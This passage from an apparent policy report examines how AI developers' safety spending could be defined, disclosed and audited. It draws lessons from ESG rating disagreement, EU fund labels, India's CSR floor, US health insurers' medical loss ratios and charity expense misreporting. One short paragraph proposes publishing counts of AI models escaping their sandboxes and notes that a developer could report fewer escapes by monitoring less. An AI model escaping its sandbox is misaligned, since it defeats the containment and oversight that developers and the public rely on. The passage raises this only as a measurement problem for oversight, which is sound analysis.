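Finally, bunching is much less useful when there are few companies. Chen and colleagues could fit a smooth curve because thousands of companies in their data reported research. If three of six AI developers reported safety shares just above a floor, it might be a coincidence, and a curve fitted to six points could not show whether it was. A regulator would instead have to follow each developer's accounts from year to year.

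## Evidence from sustainability reporting

In sustainability reporting, companies and investment funds publish figures and labels about their effects on the environment, workers and communities, and investors and customers favor those whose results look good. This is a closer comparison than research tax credits, which pay cash, because most of the reward for a high safety share would come from the people who read the disclosure.

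### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Several agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and investors use the ratings to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings have a correlation of 0.99. Some companies in one agency's top tenth were below average at another. Credit ratings agree more closely, partly because creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, while the meaning of good ESG performance depends on people's values. In this respect, "AI safety" is much more like ESG performance than like creditworthiness.

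The study separates three sources of disagreement. Scope divergence arises when agencies consider different attributes, as when one includes lobbying and another doesn't. Measurement divergence arises when they judge the same attribute differently. One agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of labor lawsuits. Weight divergence arises when they disagree about how much each attribute matters.

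To separate these sources, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. The water category, for example, has 11 indicators, with at least one from every agency. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score, and then estimated how the agency combined its scores:

rating = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + error,

where C₁ is the agency's score for a company in the first category and w₁ is the weight that best reproduces the agency's published ratings. These simple sums reproduced the ratings with 79 to 99 percent accuracy. With the ratings in a common form, the researchers could divide up the disagreement. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of it, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent.

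A dispute over what counts as AI safety is mainly a dispute about scope. The developer described earlier spends $200 million on core risk research and $300 million on trust and safety. An analyst who counts both will report $500 million, while one who counts only the research will report $200 million, because their scopes differ. If both count only the research, but one values its compute at cost and the other at the price customers pay, they will report $200 million and $300 million because their measurements differ. Weights hardly matter in a spending total, since every dollar counts the same.

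If safety figures behaved like ESG ratings, a law that settled the scope of "safety" would remove about 38 percent of the disagreement. That share may not carry over, because dollars are a common unit, which should reduce measurement disputes. The split between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, the rating agencies would have had nothing in common, and scope would have explained all the disagreement. With broad categories, a dispute about definitions can look like one about measurement. Suppose two labs both report spending on "alignment research", but only one includes training from human feedback. Under this method, the difference would count as measurement, although the labs disagree about what alignment research is. The ESG result still held when the researchers used a separate list of 26 categories,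 so it wasn't just a product of their own list.

The agencies sometimes disagreed even about facts on the public record, such as whether a company's chief executive also chaired its board. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category also tended to give it high scores in others, a halo effect that explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores. An auditor with a good opinion of a lab might similarly accept more of its doubtful entries.

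This disagreement can arise without anyone cheating. Investors pay for these ratings, so companies can't shop for a generous agency as they might with credit ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every agency use the same formula because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. Disagreement gives some protection against gaming, since a company that exploits one agency's formula may gain nothing from the others. It also weakens the incentive to improve, because companies can't tell which improvements will raise their ratings. The 2022 paper instead favors harmonizing the data that companies disclose, which would still let readers score it in their own ways.

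### Funds that chose their own label

Since March 2021, the European Union's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation has required fund managers to explain how their funds deal with sustainability. A fund that promotes environmental or social characteristics reports under Article 8, and a fund whose objective is sustainable investment reports under Article 9. Managers decide which article applies. The EU intended the articles as reporting requirements, but sellers and investors soon treated them as quality labels, with Article 9 as the higher grade.

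The regulation defined a sustainable investment loosely, as one that contributes to an environmental or social objective, does no significant harm to other such objectives and goes to a well-governed company. Two managers holding the same shares could reasonably choose different articles. The European Commission later said that Article 9 funds should hold almost only sustainable investments, and more detailed reporting requirements were due to start in January 2023. In the last three months of 2022, managers moved about 300 funds from Article 9 down to Article 8, according to the research company Morningstar. These funds held around €175 billion, roughly 40 percent of Article 9 assets.

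A manager could downgrade a fund without selling any of its holdings. The downgrades suggest that many managers had claimed more than they were willing to defend under a stricter reading of the rules. They do not suggest that the managers had lied, because the reading changed after they classified their funds. If a regulator narrowed the definition of AI safety two years into a mandate, the reported share of spending on safety could similarly fall without any researcher changing jobs.

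The European Securities and Markets Authority then issued guidelines on fund names. A fund with a term such as "ESG" or "sustainable" in its name must devote at least 80 percent of its investments to its stated environmental or social aims. Most such funds must also exclude certain companies, including any that get 1 percent or more of their revenue from coal. The guidelines have covered new funds since November 2024 and existing ones since May 2025, and hundreds of funds changed their names in response. The coal test leaves much less room for dispute than the 80 percent test, which still relies heavily on the manager's own view of which investments meet the fund's aims.

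In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the current system with three categories: sustainable funds, funds that invest in the transition to sustainability, and funds with a basic ESG approach. A fund would have to invest at least 70 percent of its portfolio according to the strategy it claims, and each category would have its own exclusions. The proposal would apply only 18 months after becoming law, so the 2021 rules still govern funds in December 2026.

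### India's 2 percent rule

India has something close to a spending floor. Since the financial year that ended in March 2015, companies above certain sizes have had to spend 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) describes a very broad list of eligible activities, including education, health, the arts and technology incubators. Companies can't count anything they would have done in the normal course of business. At first, a company could also comply by explaining why it had spent less. A company that did neither faced a fine of only about $150 for the first day and $15 for each further day.

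India's securities regulator had already required the 100 largest companies to disclose their CSR spending in the year before the rule took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found usable figures for 55 of them.

| Companies' CSR spending before the rule | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 | Total spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% (45 companies) | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
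| 2% or more (10 companies) | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

The companies below 2 percent spent more after the rule, but cuts by those above it offset 40 percent of the gain. The companies' shares were widely spread in 2014, and by 2015 many had clustered at 2 percent. High and low spenders might have drifted toward the average without the rule, but that would not explain why companies that started between 1 and 2 percent, above the median of 1 percent, also raised their shares. The sample is very small and has no comparison group, because the rule covered every large company. A comparison using thousands of companies also found that spending rose, and the proportion of affected companies reporting any CSR spending rose by 33 percentage points relative to the others.

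Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that the high spenders had used CSR to stand out. A company that could stand out by spending 4 percent when others spent nothing might need to spend 8 percent once everyone else spent 2, and might decide that the distinction wasn't worth the money. The 2 percent in the law may also have come to seem normal.

A floor on safety spending could likewise lead the most careful lab to spend less. Suppose one lab spends 12 percent of a $10 billion budget on safety and another spends 8 percent of a $5 billion budget. If a 10 percent floor leads both to spend exactly 10 percent, the smaller lab adds $100 million and the larger one cuts $200 million. Because there are only a few frontier developers, one such cut could outweigh all the other labs' increases.

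Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that companies that had spent voluntarily cut back after the law. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) puts the cut at 33 percent. The school had earlier reported a cut of 67 percent, based on a draft of the research, so the direction is more certain than the size. The 2022 brief also quotes an executive who said boards now ask of a project, "does it count as CSR", so in companies where directors ask this, the definition already affects the budget.

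The brief claims that the law reduced total CSR spending, whereas Dharmapala and Khanna found an increase. More recent totals don't resolve this. CSR spending quadrupled over a decade to 408 billion rupees, according to Business Today's *India's Rs 40,794 crore CSR economy* (2026). That makes a lasting fall in rupee spending hard to believe, but higher profits would also have raised the total. The total also doesn't show how much good the money did, and Business Today notes that the most deprived districts get a disproportionately small share.

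### Money from advertising

Companies that have to spend more on CSR can take the money from budgets that serve a similar purpose. In Dharmapala and Khanna's data, the proportion of affected companies that advertised fell relative to unaffected ones. The estimate for smaller companies was similar but not statistically significant. When news of a planned mandatory rule broke in 2010, share prices fell mainly at companies without advertising, which is consistent with advertisers having a budget to draw on.

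Rajgopal and Tantri found that companies that had been voluntary CSR spenders increased their advertising. Both findings could be right, because a company new to CSR might cut advertising to pay for it, while one whose CSR no longer impressed people might advertise more.

Neither result establishes how much relabeling took place, because a company would report less advertising and more CSR whether it canceled a billboard to pay for a clinic or only moved a marathon it already sponsored from the advertising budget to the CSR budget. Companies also had less need to relabel because they could explain a shortfall instead. Only about a third of the large companies with usable data spent 2 percent or more in the first year, and nearly all the rest offered explanations, often weak ones such as the difficulty of finding worthy causes in time. A lab facing a strict minimum for safety spending would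 not have that option.

India's draft rules on corporate social responsibility (CSR) spending, from November 2026, would expressly exclude one-off events, contributions to an organization's endowment, and giveaways of a company's own products except in disaster relief, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s draft CSR rules would change what counts as company spending* (2026). Ministry guidance already excludes some of these. An AI developer could easily count similar items as safety spending, such as a safety conference or free model access for outside researchers, which it might value at the full customer price.

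The same draft would tighten the definition but weaken a check on results by making independent assessments of CSR projects' impact voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Govt proposes major CSR rule changes* (2026) lists mental health and clean energy among the proposed additions to eligible activities. The drafts are not in force, and the ministry is taking comments until December 11. A separate bill would raise the rule's profit threshold from 50 million to 100 million rupees. Mondaq's *The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* reports that the lower house sent it to a joint parliamentary committee in March.

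Outright false reporting of CSR is probably harder than relabeling. Dharmapala and Khanna point out that the supposed beneficiaries would know they had received nothing and would likely object. A developer's internal safety research has no outside recipient who could notice a false report and object to it.

### When disclosure changed conduct

Some disclosure rules do seem to have changed companies' behavior. In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that affected companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European ones. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a reduction of about 16 percent. A 2020 draft of the first paper had estimated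 14 to 18 percent, so the estimated effect depends quite a lot on the method.

In the American case, the Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these mines with mines whose owners didn't have to do this. Inspectors issued about 11 percent fewer citations per inspection hour, and injuries fell by 13 percent, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

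The safety records were already public elsewhere, so the rule mostly brought them to new readers. Evidence from share prices and mutual funds' holdings suggests that investors gave the records more attention as a result. In the earlier model, this would be an increase in b, the reward for each unit reported.

Both changes seem to have been costly. Labor productivity fell at the mines, and the 2020 draft on British emissions found that production costs rose by 9 percent, although sales rose nearly enough to offset this. These costs are some evidence that companies changed their operations, because relabeling expenses wouldn't lower productivity or raise production costs.

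### Counted and classified figures

Emissions and citations may have improved because somebody counts them by a fixed rule, whereas a company classifies its own spending. Whether a training run is safety research depends partly on its purpose, while a ton of carbon dioxide counts the same regardless of why the company emitted it.

| Figure | Who determines it | Main incentive | Observed response |
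|---|---|---|---|
| US mine citations | Government inspectors | Investors' attention | Fewer citations and injuries |
| UK emissions | The company, using a standard method | Readers' attention | Lower emissions |
| EU fund labels | The fund's manager | Investors' money | Generous labels, then downgrades |
| Indian CSR spending | The company, within a legal list | Legal floor | Movement toward 2% from both sides |
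| Chinese research spending | The company, within tax rules | Tax cut | More research and much relabeling |

India and China are poor tests of the explanation because their rules tied the reported figure to a legal minimum or a tax cut, which gave companies more reason to relabel. The mines and the EU funds are easier to compare because both had to satisfy investors rather than meet a legal minimum. The mines improved a figure that inspectors determined, while many funds claimed a label they later gave up. This supports the explanation, but two cases from such different industries can't establish it.

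Emissions figures also involve more estimation and judgment than they appear to. Companies usually calculate emissions from fuel and electricity use, and they can change which activities fall inside the reporting boundary. If a retailer sells its trucks and hires a haulage firm to make the same deliveries, its direct emissions fall but the total stays the same. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that companies' supply-chain emissions average 11.4 times the emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. A company therefore has plenty of room to move emissions outside a narrow boundary, much as a lab can shrink its denominator by reclassifying capability research as product development.

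Underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in mine safety. Mine operators report injuries themselves and could have started leaving some out, but inspectors issue the citations, and those fell by a similar proportion.

The difference could also come from measuring results rather than spending. Emissions and injuries are harms that the public wants to reduce, so a company that cuts them has done some good whatever its motive. Spending, even if perfectly counted, is only a means of reducing harm. The available cases can't separate this explanation from the first, because the counted figures all measure harms or violations, and both spending figures rely on companies' own classifications.

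India's experience also shows that classification doesn't prevent real change. Many companies that had spent little on CSR began spending more, and much of the money presumably reached schools and clinics. The most important factor may be whether an outsider can contradict the figure without judging the company's purpose. For example, a charity can say that it never received a donation. Outsiders could probably contradict an AI developer's figure for total compute more easily than its figure for the share used for safety.

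A developer could instead publish how often its models escaped from their sandboxes. This count would be more like a mine's citations than a safety share is, because it measures events rather than intentions. But the developer would still do the counting, and could report fewer escapes by monitoring its models less. A mine can't reduce its citations this way, because inspectors visit regardless of how closely it monitors itself.

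## Evidence from audited spending ratios: health insurers and charities

American health insurers and charities both report how much of their money goes to the purpose people pay them for. Written rules define what counts, and outside examiners or auditors check at least some of the figures. Insurers must meet a legal minimum, while charities only have to satisfy donors, so the two cases roughly correspond to a spending floor and a disclosure mandate.

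### The insurers' 80 percent rule

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required health insurers to spend most of their premiums on medical claims and on improving the quality of care. The minimum is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for large employers. Regulators call this share the medical loss ratio:

ratio = (claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees).

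An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 on medical care and quality improvement has to pay its customers a $1 rebate. The remaining $20 has to cover salaries, marketing, brokers' fees and profit. In 2020 insurers paid more than $2 billion in rebates to nearly 9.8 million people, according to Davenport's *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting*.

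Quality improvement includes programs to reduce medical errors, keep patients from returning to the hospital and promote wellness. The rule counts this spending alongside claims so that insurers have no reason to cut such programs. But this part of the ratio depends most on what a cost was for, and insurers have included costs that don't belong in it. Davenport reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule, found insurers counting marketing, lobbying, corporate overhead, entertainment and travel as quality improvement. Some had spread indirect costs across departments, including those that worked on quality. Others had included their profit margins on wellness programs.

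### What examiners found

CMS began examining insurers' reports in 2015. Its examiners test each element of a report and review the documents behind it, as CMS's *MLR Examinations* explains. They have often found that an insurer's records couldn't support the amount it had claimed for quality improvement.

In its *Medica Insurance Company Final MLR Examination Report*, CMS told Medica to make sure its quality expenses met the definition and had enough documentation. The examination changed Medica's reported ratios in all seven states where it was checked, though it also found problems with premiums and taxes. In the *Pacific Source Health Plans Final MLR Examination Report*, CMS told the company not to report more for quality improvement than it had spent, and found errors that affected customers' rebates. The *HMO Louisiana 2014 Final MLR Examination Report* also found faults in quality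 spending and other items, but they made no difference to rebates.

Unlike Britain's random tax audits, these individual cases don't give an overall error rate. But they suggest that a definition and the threat of examination weren't enough to make insurers' reports accurate. CMS's *Tufts Associated HMO Final MLR Examination Report* found errors affecting rebates in the insurer's report for 2019, the rule's ninth year.

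CMS thought that unclear rules were partly to blame. In 2022 it limited what insurers could count as quality improvement to expenses "directly related" to improving care, as ACA Signups' *NBPP 2023 Part 6* describes. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million on nurses who call patients after they leave the hospital, and adds $400,000 as the program's share of headquarters costs. Before the change, an examiner would have had to decide whether $400,000 was a fair share. Under the new rule, the insurer can count only the $1 million. That figure probably understates the program's cost, since the nurses need offices and managers, but it is much easier to check.

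CMS had earlier tried almost the opposite approach. Starting with reports for 2017, insurers could claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums for quality improvement even if they had spent less, according to CMS's *Medical Loss Ratios* (2019). Insurers that took this option did not need to relabel other costs, but an insurer that spent nothing on quality got the same credit as one that spent 0.8 percent.

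The agency also reversed a decision to collect less detail from the private insurers that run Medicare plans, which have their own 85 percent minimum. For some years these insurers had to report only the final percentage and any money they owed, which gave examiners very little to check. CMS (2022) brought back the fuller reports it had required for 2014 to 2017.

### Real spending that buys little

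Some insurers raised their ratios by paying doctors and hospitals bonuses that depended on the insurer falling short of the minimum. The bonuses had nothing to do with the quality of care, but in some cases they raised the insurer's reported claims by 30 to 40 percent. This is wasteful compliance, meaning real spending that satisfies a rule but does little to achieve the rule's purpose. An auditor who checked only whether the insurer had paid the bonuses would have found nothing wrong.

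An insurer that has collected $100 and paid $73 in claims has to give up another $7, either to customers as a rebate or to hospitals as a bonus. It may choose the bonus because the hospitals' goodwill is more useful to it. The 2022 changes addressed this by counting bonuses only if they depend on clearly defined, measurable and documented standards of care.

The same incentive can raise costs even if no one arranges a suspicious bonus. Insurers negotiate with hospitals and review claims to keep their costs down. An insurer below the minimum ratio still pays for this work but has to pass the savings on to customers, so it has less reason to do it.

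Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, put this into a model. An insurer chooses a price p and an amount of cost-cutting effort e to maximize

(p − (β − e))q(p) − ψ(e),

where β is what a unit of coverage would cost without any effort, q(p) is how much coverage people buy at that price, and ψ(e) is the cost of the effort. The rule adds the condition that β − e must be at least kp, with k equal to 0.8 for individual policies. Once the insurer is at the limit, cutting its costs by $1 forces it to cut its price by $1.25. The model therefore predicts less effort and higher total claims. Premiums could go either way.

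They used insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They averaged each insurer's ratio over the five years before the rule, then compared insurers below the minimum with those that already met it. The table shows how much more the insurers below the minimum changed than the others in the market for individual policies, after allowing for earlier trends. The percentages are approximate.

| Year | Claims as a share of premiums | Claims per customer | Premiums per customer |
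|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +6.6 points | +4.8% | −3.6% |
| 2012 | +8.2 points | +9.5% | −1.0% |
| 2013 | +9.4 points | +11.2% | −0.8% |

None of the changes in premiums is statistically distinguishable from zero. An estimate that accounts for how far each insurer had been below the minimum does show a fall in premiums in the first year, but it faded. Over the three years, the ratio rose by an average of 7.3 points, roughly the affected insurers' shortfall, and claims rose by about 7 percent. In the group market, claims rose by about 2 percent, though that estimate is imprecise. The rule was intended to lower premiums, but insurers met it mostly by paying out more in claims.

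Relabeling administrative costs as quality improvement can't explain the increase in the ratio, because the researchers excluded quality improvement for lack of earlier data. It was also only about 1 percent of premiums. Administrative costs at the affected insurers did fall, but by less than 2 percent of premiums, and relabeling that whole amount as claims would explain only about a quarter of the increase. Sicker customers are also an unlikely explanation. Cicala and colleagues calculate that if enrollment had grown by 20 percent, new customers would have had to be 42 percent more expensive to insure than existing ones to account for the increase.

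It is less clear how much of the extra spending was waste. Some of it may have paid for more generous policies, and Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the increase had very likely reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs. Some may have gone to hospitals as higher prices. The data don't show how much went to each.

CMS has counted the higher ratios as a success. It estimated customers' savings by calculating what premiums would have been if insurers had paid today's claims at their old ratios. For example, an insurer might once have collected $100 and paid $73 in claims, and now collect $100 and pay $80. At the old ratio, $80 of claims would have required premiums of about $110, so CMS would count a saving of nearly $10 even though the customer still pays $100. A regulator would make a similar mistake by multiplying a developer's higher safety share by its budget and announcing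 the result as extra safety.

### The charity ratio

American charities divide their costs among programs, administration and fundraising on Form 990, a public tax filing. Charity raters use the program ratio, which is program spending divided by total spending. University of Texas at Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) notes that many managers inflate this ratio. It has no legal minimum, but earlier research linked it to donations and managers' pay.

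*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) gives an example of how much the accounting can matter. A charity raises $100,000 and spends $60,000 on programs, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. It also hires a telemarketer, who raises $25,000, keeps $18,750 as a fee and hands over the other $6,250, which the charity spends on programs.

| How the charity treats the telemarketer's fee | Program ratio |
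|---|---|
| Reports all of it as fundraising | 58% |
| Counts half of it as program spending | 66% |
| Leaves it out and reports only the $6,250 received | 69% |

The last method breaks the rules, which require charities to report the full amount raised and the fee separately. Charities may sometimes count part of the fee as program spending, because one activity can serve two purposes. For example, a cancer charity might mail a leaflet that explains how to check your skin for signs of cancer and also asks for a donation.

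Under an accounting standard from 1998, known as SOP 98-2, the charity can divide the cost of such a mailing only if it passes three tests:

- **Purpose.** The mailing has to advance the charity's mission. It fails if, for example, most of a fundraiser's pay for the work depends on how much money comes in.
- **Audience.** The charity should have chosen the recipients because they need the information or can act on it. If the list includes past donors or people picked for their ability to give, the standard presumes that the mailing fails unless the charity can show otherwise.
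- **Content.** The mailing has to ask people to do something specific that helps the mission, such as checking their skin. Asking for money isn't enough.

If a mailing fails any one of these tests, the charity must generally count its whole cost as fundraising, including the cost of printing the medical advice. Charities therefore can't compromise by claiming half of a doubtful cost as program spending. The tests also rely partly on evidence an auditor can inspect, such as the fundraiser's contract and the mailing list, so the auditor doesn't have to take the charity's word for its motives. The next section discusses whether similar tests could classify AI research.

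Charities didn't welcome this kind of rule. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game* reports that many argued that newsletters combining information with appeals should count as program materials. The article also points out that charities that report their costs accurately are at a disadvantage in competing for donations.

### Charities that raise money for nothing

A surprising number of charities say they spend nothing on fundraising. The business magazine CFO (2007) cites a study in which 37 percent of nonprofits that raised at least $50,000 reported no fundraising costs, as did nearly a fifth of those that raised more than $5 million.

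Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, tested whether these zeros were true. They searched the charities' websites for signs of fundraising and, where they could, compared the public form with the charity's audited accounts, as Michelle Yetman told Byrne (2024) in *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*. The accounts often showed fundraising costs that were missing from the form. Misreporting was also more common where donations or managers' pay gave a charity more reason to want a high ratio, which suggests that some of it was deliberate.

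A charity that reports no fundraising costs isn't always misreporting. Allen, Corradino and McAllister (2024), in *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting*, consider whether some charities report none because a related organization supports them. An AI developer could likewise report no spending on a safety project if its parent company paid for it.

Some states require telemarketers to report what they raised and how much they kept. Keating and colleagues compared these independent reports with the forms that 1,382 nonprofits filed over several years. In 27 percent of cases, the nonprofit seemed to have left out the telemarketer's fee, and in another 9 percent it seemed to have put part of the fee in another category. A more cautious test, which allowed for mismatched reporting years, reduced these figures to 14 and 4 percent.

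The researchers think these errors come more from ignorance than from dishonesty. Small organizations with simple accounts made most of them, and organizations with the most expensive telemarketing campaigns were no more likely than others to hide the cost.

### What accountants and auditors changed

Krishnan and colleagues found that charities using an outside accountant were less likely to misreport, and that SOP 98-2 also reduced misreporting. Keating and colleagues found no significant effect of either. The studies covered different charities and different errors. Keating and colleagues, who measured audits separately, also suggest that the earlier study's measure of accountant use may have partly captured whether a charity was audited.

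Requiring an audit made nonprofits about 34 percentage points less likely to leave out the telemarketer's fee. It had almost no effect on whether nonprofits that reported the fee put part of it in another category. This is consistent with auditors being good at enforcing a clear rule but reluctant to overrule a judgment about what a cost was for. The second result is weak evidence, though, because nearly all the nonprofits in that comparison were required to have audits, so there were few others to compare them with.

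AI developers would be much more likely to put a real cost in a favorable category than to leave one out by mistake. The charity studies give little reason to think that an ordinary audit would stop this kind of misclassification.

Audits also do limited good if the public reads a different document. The IRS rarely checks Form 990, partly because no tax depends on it. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* describes a charity whose audited accounts showed more than $500,000 in fundraising costs. Nobody at the charity noticed a reporting error involving those costs until researchers asked about it almost a year later. An audited safety figure would likewise be of little use if the developer advertised a different one.

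Even audited accounts aren't always right. Nonprofit Accounting Basics mentions an organization that reported zero fundraising costs in its financial statement, although one of its employees did nothing but fundraising.

Penalties might help, but who should pay them may depend on the organization. Parker's *Why Do Nonprofits Misreport Their Financial Performance?* describes research which found that penalizing the organization worked better where managers' pay was low, and penalizing the manager worked better where it was high. Because AI executives are extremely well paid, this is some reason to make one of them personally responsible for the safety figure, although they may not behave as charity managers do.

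### Which conditions an AI safety ratio would share

The insurers' ratio has an advantage over a safety share because it depends less on the company's own judgment. Nearly all the spending it counts is claims, which are bills from doctors and hospitals. Only about 1 percent of premiums depends on the insurer's opinion of what improves quality. An AI developer would itself classify almost all the spending in its safety figure.

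| Condition | Insurers | Charities | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the reported spending | Medical bills | Costs the charity classifies | Costs the developer would classify |
| Reason to report more | Avoiding rebates | Donations and managers' pay | Reputation, or avoiding a penalty under a floor |
| Outside evidence | Providers' bills | Telemarketers' reports in some states | Some records of total compute, but few of its purpose |

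The insurers' success in reaching 80 percent is therefore poor evidence that developers would reach a safety floor without relabeling. Spending on quality improvement is a better comparison. Its definition allowed examiners to reject lobbying and travel, and the 2022 rule removed arguments about overhead. A similar rule could keep a developer from charging part of its chief executive's salary to safety. It would do less to prevent the relabeling of post-training, because a training run's salaries and compute are direct costs whether or not the run is mainly for safety.

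Wasteful compliance could also carry over to AI. Suppose a developer with a $10 billion budget must spend at least 10 percent of it on safety but expects to spend only 8 percent. If the law made it pay any shortfall as a fine, it would lose $200 million whether it spent the money on safety or paid the fine. It could hire researchers, but late in the year it would be quicker to rerun old safety tests on a few thousand more chips. A tighter definition of safety spending wouldn't help, because an auditor could confirm that the tests were for safety and that the developer had paid for them. Somebody would have to judge whether the tests were worth running.

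Under a disclosure mandate alone, the developer would keep whatever it didn't spend, so it would have less reason to waste money and more reason to relabel other spending as safety, which is cheaper. That is closer to the charities' position. But donors may read disclosures more closely than expected. In then-unpublished research that Yetman described to Byrne, donors punished a charity less after a theft if it clearly explained what had happened. If customers and recruits read safety disclosures with similar care, a developer that showed which projects its figure included might gain more than one that reported a higher figure without explanation.

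## Ways to define and check safety spending

A regulator who wants a safety figure that developers can't easily inflate has to specify what counts as safety spending and find someone able to check it. The developer in the earlier example, with its $10 billion budget, has three teams whose spending would be hard to classify under any definition. It spends $300 million on moderators and other trust and safety staff, $150 million on compliance, and $500 million on post-training that makes its models better at refusing dangerous requests and more useful to customers.

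### A list of activities

The simplest way to define safety spending is to list the kinds of work that count. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent US tax credit for research in eight areas: AI governance, security, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. A developer would also have to publish its findings and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

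The list would exclude most of the moderators, because banning scammers isn't research, but it would include part of the compliance team. The governance area covers developing "oversight frameworks and risk management practices", so the lawyers who write the developer's risk policy might qualify. The developer must have such a policy to get the credit, so it could claim the credit for part of the cost of becoming eligible.

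All $500 million of post-training could qualify as alignment, which the memo describes as work to make AI systems align with human values. Some product design might qualify as human-AI collaboration, which includes any research on how people and AI can work together effectively. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explanation from the same group, calls the approach "expansive". The memo describes fairness as finding and reducing discrimination, but Haykel describes it as ensuring that all users get comparable benefits, which could include making a chatbot better at Portuguese.

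The main attraction of a list is that an accountant can apply it without guessing at anyone's motives. A broad list also makes sense if the government wants more of everything on it. But this one would give the most credit for what developers already do most. The example developer would get two and a half times as much credit for its post-training as for its core risk research.

The proposal tries to avoid paying for existing work by requiring a developer's qualifying spending to exceed the previous year's. In Haykel's example, though, a company that spends $40 million gets a credit of 25 percent of the full amount, or $10 million. The baseline therefore works like the Chinese research threshold. If the company had spent $39.9 million the year before, it would get the full $10 million for spending $100,000 more, and nothing if its spending stayed the same. A credit on the increase alone would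 be worth $25,000.

The size of the reward is also unclear. Haykel treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the company $2.1 million at the 21 percent federal corporate rate. A tax credit normally comes straight off the tax bill, so it would save the full $10 million. A developer would therefore gain about 5 cents for each relabeled dollar under an exemption, or 25 cents under a credit.

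A baseline in dollars does little in an industry that grows this fast. Suppose the example developer spent $180 million on core risk research and $400 million on post-training last year, and now spends $200 million and $500 million. Even if it counts both years the same way, its qualifying spending rises from $580 million to $700 million. It would get $175 million under a credit on the whole amount and $30 million under a credit on the increase, but $25 million of that $30 million would be for post-training that it would probably have expanded anyway.

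### The main purpose of the work

A narrower rule would count only work whose main purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It would exclude all the moderators except a few who look for customers trying to make weapons. It would also exclude the privacy and copyright lawyers but count the staff who write the catastrophic-risk framework.

Whether post-training counts as safety spending depends on who states its purpose. A manager could sincerely describe the same training run as a way to make the model safer or a way to please customers. Ren and colleagues give a reason to distrust such descriptions. They set out plausible intuitive arguments for and against treating alignment as a separate safety topic. An argument for it is that alignment concerns what a model aims at, not what it can do. An argument against it is that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please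 them makes it smarter. Ren and colleagues conclude that such arguments are an unreliable guide and that researchers have to measure.

An auditor could look for physical evidence of a project's purpose. Under the rules for charities' mixed mailings, fundraisers' contracts and mailing lists serve as such evidence. For an AI project, she could check whether the team's bonuses depend mostly on sales or user ratings, whether the team named a safety result as its goal before it started, and whether the people who decide on releases ever saw the findings.

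If a project had to pass all these tests to count, the post-training group would probably fail the one on bonuses. None of its $500 million would then count, including the work on getting models to refuse to help with nerve agents. The developer might respond by moving the refusal work to a separate team with its own goals and a budget of, say, $60 million. This would partly be a reorganization on paper, but it would produce a cost that an auditor could trace. The developer could also rewrite everyone's bonus plan to mention safety, which takes only somewhat more effort than renaming a team.

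### Whether the developer would do the work anyway

Many readers want to know what a developer gives up for safety. A rule could try to measure this by excluding anything the company would do for profit or because the law requires it. This would exclude spending on the moderators and the compliance team. It would also exclude most of the post-training, because few people would pay for a model that ignored their instructions. Much of the $200 million for core risk research would presumably still count.

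In principle, the best definition measures safety spending against what the company would have done otherwise. It is probably the worst one to use in practice, because the company knows more than anyone else about what it would have done and has a strong incentive to exaggerate what it gave up.

The rule could also distort the figure. Suppose one lab has always tested its models for dangerous skills, and a new law requires every lab to do the same. The first lab would have to stop counting the cost of its tests, so its reported safety share would fall even though it was still running them.

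A regulator could use rivals' spending as a rough baseline. If most labs spent 4 percent of their revenue on moderation and one spent 5 percent, that lab could count the extra percentage point as safety spending. But this would require comparable figures from every lab, and a lab might spend more on moderation only because its customers misused its products more.

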